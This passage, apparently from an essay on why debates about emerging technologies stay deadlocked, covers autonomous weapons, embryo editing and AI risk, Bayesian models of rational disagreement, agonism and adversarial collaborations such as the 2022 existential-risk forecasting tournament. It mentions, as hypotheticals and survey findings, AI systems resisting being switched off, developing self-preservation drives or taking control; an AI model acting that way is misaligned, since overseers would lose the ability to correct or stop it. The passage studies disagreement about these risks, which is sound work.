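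Another addition is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account from 2018, sets two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and everything it does must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. These conditions turn Sparrow's objection into a requirement for designers, but they don't show that anyone can meet it with a machine that learns, the kind Sparrow's objection was about.

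Sparrow has also argued that most people find these weapons repugnant, and that using them anyway would show disrespect. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56% opposed the weapons, which is some evidence for the first claim. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, says the older arguments have hardened and examines this one as a way around them. He concludes that public attitudes give a fairly weak reason to hold back.

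There is still little evidence for either side's main claim. Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers in similar conditions, and no such comparison seems to be public. No court appears to have tried anyone for a killing in which an autonomous weapon chose the target. Such a trial would show whether the responsibility gap is as wide as Sparrow thinks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, still presents the dispute as one between the weapons' precision and the wrongness of the act itself.

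### How much do the arguments really repeat?

In 2013 a group of Dutch researchers used Swierstra and Rip's scheme to examine the debate, mostly among experts, about tissue engineering, the growing of replacement tissue from living cells. Arguments about consequences were by far the most common, though many papers also discussed rights and duties. Justice came up only occasionally, and only some arguments about the good life appeared. Almost nobody discussed how the technology might change moral opinion. The result fits the claim that debates lean toward consequences, but it also shows that a debate can run for years without using all the arguments in the scheme.

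This preference causes trouble early on, when the consequences are still guesswork. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) says that ethical debate about emerging technologies therefore risks becoming too speculative. The preference doesn't always fade as a technology matures. According to the bioethicist Seppe Segers, practical questions about safety, usefulness and misuse seem to be gaining ground on objections about dignity and unnaturalness in the debate on heritable editing.

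The largest count, *The ethics of clinical applications of germline genome modification* (2018) by Van Dijke, Bosch and colleagues, covers the same debate. It collected 180 articles published between 2011 and mid-2016 and listed every reason they gave for or against using the technique in patients. It found 169 reasons, 90 in favor and 79 against. That is a lot for a debate that is supposed to repeat itself, but they fell into only 13 categories, most of which fit the scheme easily. One category, "comparability to acceptable processes", is the argument from precedent under another name. No article gave more than 60 of the 169 reasons, so a debate can contain far more arguments than any one person in it has read.

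Evidence about autonomous weapons is thinner. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, analyzed 43 documents connected with the 2018 UN talks. They left out some governments' statements partly because the content was so repetitive, and they called the legal scholarship repetitive too, but they didn't count the repetitions. The two editions from Human Rights Watch allow a rough comparison. The 2014 edition answers 12 claims by critics of a ban, and the 2016 edition answers 16, but the passage on the central question of whether machines could tell soldiers from civilians is nearly the same in both, including the quotations from opponents.

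No similar count seems to exist for AI. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) found that the discussion of quantum computing and related technologies repeats much of the one about nanotechnology. It warns against the "novelty trap", in which people treat every issue as new and learn nothing from earlier debates, and the opposite "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a real difference as an old worry.

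None of these studies is a strong test of whether the same arguments recur. Swierstra himself says that people justify almost anything by its consequences, by duties or by virtues, so a scheme with a place for all three will fit nearly any debate. A better test would be to list the arguments used in one year and count how many of the arguments used ten years later were not on that list.

### When repeating an argument is reasonable

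People sometimes repeat an argument because it is sound and nobody has answered it, which is a fair objection to this explanation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three common objections: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger comes from people, not machines, and that there will be many chances to step in before a catastrophe. These had circulated in the press for years, but academic writers had paid them little or no attention, so skeptics who kept repeating them were still waiting for a reply.

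More often the two sides disagree about whether a reply answered the objection. In *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016) reviewed the objections to editing embryos and concluded that they fail and that pursuing the technique is "morally desirable". Opponents went on making several of those objections. Gyngell and colleagues probably see this as stubbornness, while their opponents presumably think the reply failed, and the repetition itself doesn't show who is right.

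An old argument may also be new to its audience. The senators who took up AI in 2023 had not spent twenty years discussing it in philosophy seminars, so a good argument was worth repeating to them even if specialists were tired of it. This defense of repetition is weaker for the talks on autonomous weapons. By 2018 governments had been meeting on the subject for four years, and many delegates must have known one another's statements well. They may have been speaking for the record or for voters at home.

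Speakers can also leave out what is new in their own positions. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh many considerations when forming policy on autonomous weapons but rarely mention them in the talks. The debate can therefore look like a choice for or against a treaty, even though the governments' positions are more varied.

Arguments borrowed from an earlier debate can also fit a new one badly. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied its strategy from successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. A treaty can name a landmine and a photograph can show one, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes with a software update, so arguments made for landmines miss much of the problem. This is stronger evidence for the explanation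 than repetition alone, because here an old argument replaced a closer look at the new technology.

### Struggle and the map

Swierstra and Rip did not want to cure debates of conflict. They contrasted the agora, the Athenian marketplace where citizens were supposed to reason their way to agreement, with the arena, where some people win and others lose. Debates about technology, they thought, belong in the arena, and struggle may teach people more than a search for consensus. Even someone who only wants to win has to give reasons in public, and so has to learn what opponents will say. (Some philosophers go further and defend lasting disagreement as healthy, a view that belongs with the fifth explanation.)

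A European research project on nanotechnology, in which Shelley-Egan took part, supports part of this. It found that official dialogues had become polite conversations in which everyone could speak but no decision followed that required anyone to give anything up. Participants therefore had little need to answer one another. But people learn from struggle only if they can lose a point, and that hasn't really happened when the same argument returns unchanged in every debate.

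Mapping the debate is one way to discourage repetition. People from both camps would write down the known arguments and replies in words that each camp accepts as fair. The meeting or journal would then take only additions, such as a new argument, new evidence or a reply to an unanswered point. Old arguments would stay on the map, so a sound one would still count even if nobody repeated it.

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean mapped and numbered the arguments about climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) reconstructs one cluster of their map in formal logic. Five arguments from risk in that cluster support the conclusion that using the technology would be wrong. Only two of them have a counterargument there, so anyone who wants to defend climate engineering can see which three to try to answer.

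*Why They Disagree* (2025) does something similar for AI by splitting well-known people's opinions into premises. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, thinks the warnings about AI are contradictory because they describe a system clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug could derail it. Once that premise is separated out, a safety researcher can reply that a system may be very good at reaching goals and still have the wrong goal because of a mistake in its training. Andreessen's side would then have to explain what is wrong with that reply, and neither side could switch to a different argument, such as one about China.

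Mapping the arguments in a debate doesn't show which ones are good. *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons* recommends asking which reasons people have given and keeping that factual question separate from the ethical one. Even so, *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful* (2022) urges bioethicists to stop calling their literature surveys "systematic reviews". The term comes from medicine, where such reviews combine the results of trials, so readers may expect a verdict that a list of reasons can't provide.

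If reused arguments keep these debates stuck, the debates should change fairly quickly once both camps accept a map of the arguments. People should stop defending points that nobody disputes, fewer arguments should go unanswered, and some participants should change their views when they find that an objection they relied on has a good answer. If both camps agree that the map is fair and complete but keep exactly the same positions, the repetition was a symptom of something else.

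## Explanation five: the disagreement is reasonable

Both camps may still disagree for years even if they accept a map of the arguments, no veto or salary depends on the outcome, and nobody fears losing friends. Limited evidence and different values can lead even careful people to different conclusions.

### Two people and one piece of evidence

Bayes's rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, tells people how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely gives it odds of 4 to 1, because 80 is four times 20. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

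new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, and Ben thinks it 5% likely. A laboratory publishes a test result that both agree is three times as probable if the systems will resist as it is if they won't. Ann's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or 92.3%. Ben's rise from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, or 13.6%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and become more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 75 percentage points to 78.7. Someone who measured only the gap could wrongly conclude that the evidence had pushed them in opposite directions.

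Further findings of the same strength would have these effects:

| Findings both accept | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 75.0 |
| 1 | 92.3% | 13.6% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 32.1% | 65.2 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 58.7% | 40.4 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 81.0% | 18.7 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 92.7% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 2.5 |

The gap starts to shrink with the second finding, and Ben passes 95% with the sixth. People who accept the same evidence will therefore eventually agree, if there is enough of it and the findings are independent. Six tests that share a flaw provide little more evidence than one. Independent findings come slowly in these debates, since nobody can observe several extinctions and compare them, and the effects of embryo editing on later generations will take decades to appear.

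Ben may also not accept the result. If he thinks the laboratory would have published it whether or not the claim is true, his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 5%. If he is more suspicious, he might think that a laboratory so keen to raise the alarm would have found something more dramatic if the claim were true. He would then consider a middling result half as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. His ratio would be 0.5, and he would fall to 2.6% while Ann rises to 92.3%.

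We can check whether Ben is reasoning or making excuses. If a middling result counts against the claim, the absence of one has to count in favor. Say he thinks such a result has a 20% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. When the laboratory publishes nothing, his estimate that the claim is true should rise from 5% to 6.6%. If he lowers his estimate whenever the laboratory reports something and never raises it when it doesn't, he has broken this rule.

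### When the same evidence confirms both sides

Two people can read the same evidence and each become more certain of their own view without being irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when Bayes's rule allows this, which psychologists have often treated as a sure sign of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

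More generally, suppose two people agree about how the evidence depends on everything else and differ only in their starting beliefs. If their only relevant disagreement is about the claim in dispute, the evidence must shift their beliefs in the same direction. It can shift them in opposite directions if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white or whether a laboratory is honest.

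Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies. One study found that executions deter crime, and the other found that they don't. Afterward, each group was more convinced of its original view. Both groups could have been reasoning well. A supporter might be 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but think most experts probably disagree with her. She might also assume that studies get the right answer nine times in ten if the experts are right, but only half the time if the experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Two contradictory studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong, which makes it more likely that she is right. Bayes's rule takes her from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the mirror-image beliefs goes from 20% to about 12%.

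Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment made such assumptions, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they could control what people believed beforehand. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one in the opposite class. The test that pointed to the rare disease was probably wrong, so a careful reasoner would become more confident in the class that had seemed more likely at the start.

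When participants first had to say which test they trusted more, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% of those whose results gave no reason to prefer either test. Without that question, the most common reaction to the same results was to become less certain (40%). People's starting beliefs changed how they read the results, as the rule requires, but many people did not follow the rule. This is some evidence that people can polarize for good reasons, in a task where they had no group to defend. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* can't show how often this happens in a real controversy.

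*Rational Polarization* identifies a problem with all models of this kind. On the standard assumptions, a person's opinion today has to match their best estimate of what they will reasonably think later. If Ben already knows that the next ten reports will make him more skeptical, he should be more skeptical now. But people in long debates can often predict such shifts. A student who takes a job with a campaign against autonomous weapons has a fair idea of which way five years there will push her opinion. Either she will be reasoning badly, as Kahan's account of group loyalty suggests, or the standard assumptions are too strict. *Rational Polarization* takes the second view, so even the philosophers and psychologists who defend polarization as reasonable disagree about which rules it may break.

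### Scientists who stop trusting one another

In the example, Ben distrusted the laboratory from the start. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, show that distrust can also grow out of a disagreement. Their computer model has between 2 and 20 scientists, who choose between two treatments. Everyone knows the first works half the time. The second works more often, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better or a little worse than the first. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the second is better. In each round, each uses whichever treatment they think is better and shares all their results with everyone. They have the same goal, and nobody lies.

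Simulated scientists who trust one another fully always end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall then made each scientist discount a colleague's results more heavily the further apart their beliefs were, and ignore those results beyond a certain distance. Across all the settings they tried, the group split permanently in 50% of the simulations, agreed on the better treatment in 40% and agreed on the worse one in 10%. The exact shares mean little because they depend on the settings, but they show that such splits happen easily.

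The split develops in small steps. Suppose one scientist is 60% confident in the second treatment and another is 30% confident. The first tries it, gets good results and rises to 88%. The second takes those results less seriously and rises only to 45%. Both have moved toward the truth, but they are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so the second scientist will discount the next results even more. As long as he is below 50%, he won't try the treatment himself, so he will have no results of his own to change his mind.

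The result depends on several assumptions. A lasting split occurs only if scientists at some point ignore their opponents' results completely. If they only discount those results, they eventually agree, though it takes two or three times as long. Trust in the model depends only on how similar two people's beliefs are about this one question, whereas real scientists also know who has done careful work before. The model also counts a single holdout as a split. O'Connor and Weatherall defend this way of judging colleagues on the grounds that scientists have to judge one another's reliability somehow and their own beliefs are the obvious guide, but they don't claim it is strictly rational.

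Their real-life example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that antibiotics usually cure. Some patients still have pain and exhaustion after treatment. A minority of doctors believe the infection persists and prescribe antibiotics for months. They point to studies in which monkeys still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors think earlier damage or another illness causes the symptoms, and cite randomized trials in which long courses of antibiotics didn't help. Nearly all these doctors want to help patients, and they can read the same journals. But many in the majority regard the others as quacks, and the others suspect the majority of serving industry. Allen Steere, the doctor who first identified the disease, was receiving death threats by the 1990s after urging more caution in diagnosing it.

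In the model, the scientists split even though everyone saw all the results. If real camps work the same way, it would not be enough for AI safety and AI ethics researchers to read each other's papers. They would also need a reason to trust what they read.

### More facts, same quarrel

People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that research often prolongs such disputes because it supplies each side with sound facts of its own. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Climate change, for example, involves energy, farming, public health, wildlife and economic growth, each with its own experts and findings. Nobody can combine all these findings, so people have to choose which ones to stress, partly according to their values.

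Sarewitz thinks scientific disciplines also carry values. In 2001 the ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported in *Nature* that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico. The strongest critics were genetic engineers, who thought the laboratory work far too weak to support the claim. An ecologist who studied how genes spread among plants admitted the flaws but thought the main finding stood. Each side accused the other of serving either the biotechnology industry or its opponents. Sarewitz thinks the quarrel would have continued even without those interests, because genetic engineers work to control individual plants while ecologists expect surprises from whole ecosystems.

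More research can even make people less certain. For over a decade, hydrologists estimated that water seeped through Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, at between 0.1 and 1 millimeter a year. Then workers dug a tunnel, and 300 meters down scientists found traces of fallout from nuclear weapons tests, which meant some water had reached that depth in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate at between 1 and 30 millimeters a year.

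Sarewitz contrasts these cases with the American presidential election of 2000, which came down to 537 votes in Florida. A later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid, so even counting votes was not a purely factual task. The courts settled the matter in 36 days without establishing the true number. Sarewitz concludes that people should first debate their values through politics, and that science can help afterward.

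Sarewitz may underrate what research can settle. One of his examples was that satellites had recorded less warming higher up than thermometers had at the surface, which gave skeptics a respectable argument. Within a few years, researchers traced much of the mismatch to errors in the satellite and weather-balloon records. The American political fight over climate policy continued anyway, as he would have expected, but the skeptics had lost a good argument. People also struggle to settle values first when they don't yet know what is at stake. A parliament can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept from embryo editing before anyone has measured the risk.

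In their 1994 book *Frame Reflection*, Donald Schön and Martin Rein give a broader explanation of why facts settle so little. They argue that people in stubborn policy disputes have different frames, or ideas of what kind of problem they face, and that the frame determines which facts are relevant. In the argument over autonomous weapons, for example, Arkin's frame is civilian deaths and Sparrow's is responsibility. Laetus in Praesens summarizes Schön as saying that people can settle a disagreement reasonably within a frame, but that someone sufficiently attached to a frame can make any evidence fit it.

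In Chattanooga, Tennessee, officials proposed new facilities to reduce hazardous air pollution. Residents saw the facilities as hazardous waste incinerators and opposed them. According to *Frame Changes and the Management of Intractable Conflicts* (2006), the two sides never sat down to talk, because the residents thought the officials were callous and the officials thought the residents were irrational. Schön and Rein proposed that opponents examine their own frames together and try to build a new one. This has helped in some conflicts, but frames often stay the same for years because they come with people's jobs and place in the community.

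### Do values divide the AI camps?

If values explained the AI debate, people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't would disagree about what is worth protecting. *Why They Disagree* tested this on guests from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about science and technology, recorded from 2018 to 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects and sorted the premises behind them into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

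For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found that the two arguments truly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. They then looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
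| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and less about values than one would expect from how often values came up. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

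The debate over jobs was also mostly about forecasts and causes. In the debate over AI companions, values and definitions caused a larger share of the disagreements than in the other two, but there were too few speakers to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that such software makes people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that, but he doubted that comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person.

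Speakers often leave their values unsaid, which could make a value conflict look like a factual one. The study used models to fill in the missing premises, and by their estimate speakers left about 42% of the value premises unstated, but these guesses are weaker evidence than the speakers' own words. Everyone also agrees that extinction would be terrible, so a debate about whether AI will cause a catastrophe leaves little room for a conflict of values. The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics over which harms deserve money first leaves much more room for one, but the study did not compare those two camps. On the narrower question of catastrophe, the study is good evidence that the camps differ mainly in their expectations, as Ann and Ben do.

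### Do the skeptics simply know less?

Reasonable disagreement requires that both sides know the arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which found the "tool" and "agent" outlooks, raises some doubt that they do. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among the experts who knew that idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

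Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, a good textbook could reduce much of the disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was weak (−0.23), so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the differences in that opinion. The cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And experts can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, although most of them barely knew the term.

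The survey included a small test of whether reading changes opinions. Each participant read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and after. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. The passages were short and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, so the test can't rule out that a longer course would change minds. AI has also improved a great deal since the survey, and the same experts might answer differently now.

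The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge, and were somewhat less familiar than the others with the harder technical ideas in machine learning. Each camp may have something to learn from the other, and if so, part of their disagreement comes from missing knowledge and isn't reasonable disagreement.

### Is lasting conflict healthy?

Some political philosophers, most famously Chantal Mouffe, would not want these debates to end in agreement. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), Mouffe criticizes philosophers who hope that free and equal citizens can reason their way to a consensus. She argues that values such as liberty and equality conflict, that people interpret them differently, and that no argument can prove one interpretation right. In her view, any consensus therefore leaves somebody out and reflects who had the power to define it. She warns that when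 politicians pretend otherwise, people lose interest in politics or take their anger to movements that reject democracy.

Her alternative is to turn enemies, whom we seek to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept because we share a commitment to democracy. This view is called agonism, from *agon*, the Greek word for a contest. Mouffe allows for compromises but calls them "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". Other thinkers in the tradition, such as William Connolly, have their own versions, which Yamamoto sorts into three strands.

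Her view suits some questions in the three debates better than others. People may never agree on whether parents should be free to choose their children's traits, and a society that keeps arguing about it may make better rules than one that declares it settled. But whether an AI system will resist being switched off is a question of fact. One camp is wrong about it, and if that camp is Ben's, permanent disagreement could be a disaster.

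Disagreement can still help with factual questions. When the scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model all settled on the worse treatment, nobody tested the better one again. A stubborn minority would have kept producing evidence about it. On the whole, though, distrust left more scientists with the false belief. Persistence seems useful when dissenters keep testing their idea and harmful when people stop listening.

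Critics also question whether Mouffe's theory is coherent. Adversaries need to share some principles, but she doesn't fully explain how people come to share them if reason can't produce agreement. And if every consensus rests on power, it is hard to say why a democratic consensus is better than one imposed by a dictator. In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, Knops (2012) argues that an adjusted version of her view is compatible with the reasoned discussion she attacks. He was replying to Gürsözlü, who defended Mouffe's theory as coherent and distinct, and Fives, who wanted to reject it as incoherent. Both said that her theory could not be combined with that kind of discussion.

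### What well-informed opponents should do

If this explanation is right, well-informed opponents who talk at length should come to understand each other but still disagree. Each should be able to state the other's case in terms the other accepts. They should also be able to say why they disagree. One may trust a source that the other doesn't, they may rank a value differently or, as forecasters in one project on AI risk found, they may have broadly different worldviews. Their estimates should shift a little, often in the same direction. The practical aim would then be a settlement like Germany's on stem cells.

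The group-identity explanation also predicts that opponents will rarely converge, so a failure to agree can't decide between the two explanations. A better check is to ask Ann and Ben before a test which result would change their minds, and by how much. If they disagree reasonably, they will keep to their answers when the result arrives, but if they are defending a group, whoever dislikes the result will find fault with the test.

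If a few weeks of good conversation brought most opponents close to agreement, that would count against this explanation, since their disagreement would probably have come from not knowing each other's reasons.

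## Adversarial collaboration: what happened when opponents worked together

Opponents in an entrenched debate seldom spend weeks working on the same question, but in an adversarial collaboration they agree to design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side. Psychologists devised the method for disputes that an experiment can settle. In 2023 a research group adapted it to the question of how dangerous AI is, which no experiment can answer yet.

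### Where the method came from

When scientists disagree, each side usually runs its own experiments and criticizes the other's. Each uses the procedures it trusts, so both can keep getting the results they expected. This had happened to the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez by the 1980s. Erez kept finding that people perform better when they help set their own goals, and Latham kept finding that goals assigned by someone else work just as well. In 1988 they published a set of experiments they had designed together, with their colleague Edwin Locke mediating. Most of the difference turned out to come from how they assigned the goals. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had simply announced it.

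Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, named the method in a 2001 paper with his opponent Ralph Hertwig and a neutral arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Kahneman had shown that people who read about Linda, a politically active woman, often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought people would stop making the mistake if the wording were clearer and they were asked how many of a hundred such women fit each description. In the joint experiments, people still made the mistake when asked about numbers of women. Hertwig's wording eliminated it, but only after the researchers removed the unrelated items from the list of answers. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted these results differently, and the paper includes both interpretations.

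The paper also proposed rules for anyone who wanted to try the same thing:

1. The opponents agree on a first experiment. Each says which results would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would interpret a result they did not expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can remember it differently later.
2. They accept in advance that the first experiment will probably not settle the matter, and each side may propose another after seeing the results.
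3. The arbiter resolves disagreements about the design and controls the data. If one opponent pulls out, the arbiter may publish with the other.
4. They write one paper together. If they still disagree about what the results mean, each adds a discussion of a length fixed beforehand.

Neutral umpires often also ask each side to show that it can describe the other's view without caricature, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

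Few opponents give up their theory at the end. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Several in this last group said they had learned when their own idea holds and when their opponent's does, much as Latham and Erez had. Other collaborations end with both sides claiming victory, as some participants could in the test of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues.

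### Two theories of consciousness

A joint test can also leave researchers in a field angrier than before. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a unified whole, and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures.

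The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and went partly against both theories. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while a picture was visible, but they did not. The second predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find.

They had presented early results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory, and said the experiments had not tested its central claims. The rules of an adversarial collaboration bind only the people who agree to them, so other researchers were free to reject the test.

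The objection about central claims points to a weakness in the method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports another joint test in the same field, explains that rival theories often try to explain different things. An experiment designed for one theory may have little to do with the others, so their supporters must add assumptions to get a prediction and then have little confidence in it. If the opponents insist on a test for which every theory has a prediction, they may end up testing a side issue.

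### AI as an assistant

Mellers, who arbitrated the 2001 collaboration, has since tried using AI to help with study design. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. Two camps disagreed over whether people overestimate it further when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives.

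Language models sorted the camps' claims, picked out the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The opponents refined the designs and ran two studies, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the viewers' communities. The extra overestimate did appear, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then moved closer together.

The study had no comparison group of opponents who worked without AI, so it can't show that the AI made the difference. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. It might be harder for an AI to seem impartial in a debate about AI itself, where each camp could suspect that the model had picked up the other's views from its developer. The dispute about crowds was also the kind that is easier to settle, since an experiment could answer it.

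### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) pointed out that ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit the question either, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a different kind of contest at the Forecasting Research Institute, which paid people partly for being persuasive.

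The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, disease and AI. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. Participants forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams. They could earn bonuses by writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and by correctly predicting what the others would forecast. Organizers could score both without waiting until 2100 to see which forecasts were right.

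| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are the AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

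Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have changed their forecasts so little because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of carefully applying Bayes's rule, and did so more freely because no result would embarrass them for decades. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. But Bayes's rule doesn't require much movement here. Like Ann and Ben in the earlier example, the participants needed several strong pieces of evidence to bring their forecasts together, and four months of discussion gave them mostly arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two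 groups about equally accurate on short-range questions, so neither could point to a better record.

Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the announcement. One, whose dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been an unusual group.

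### Eight weeks, 22 people

The institute designed its next project partly to find out whether such complaints explained the result. It ran in April and May 2023 with far fewer people, who had much more contact with one another. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the first of them.

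Participants argued on an online forum and had a one-on-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. On the calls, they had to summarize each other's views and then look together for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change one or both of their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

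The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
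| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly but their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these changes had little to do with the skeptics. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought it somewhat more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

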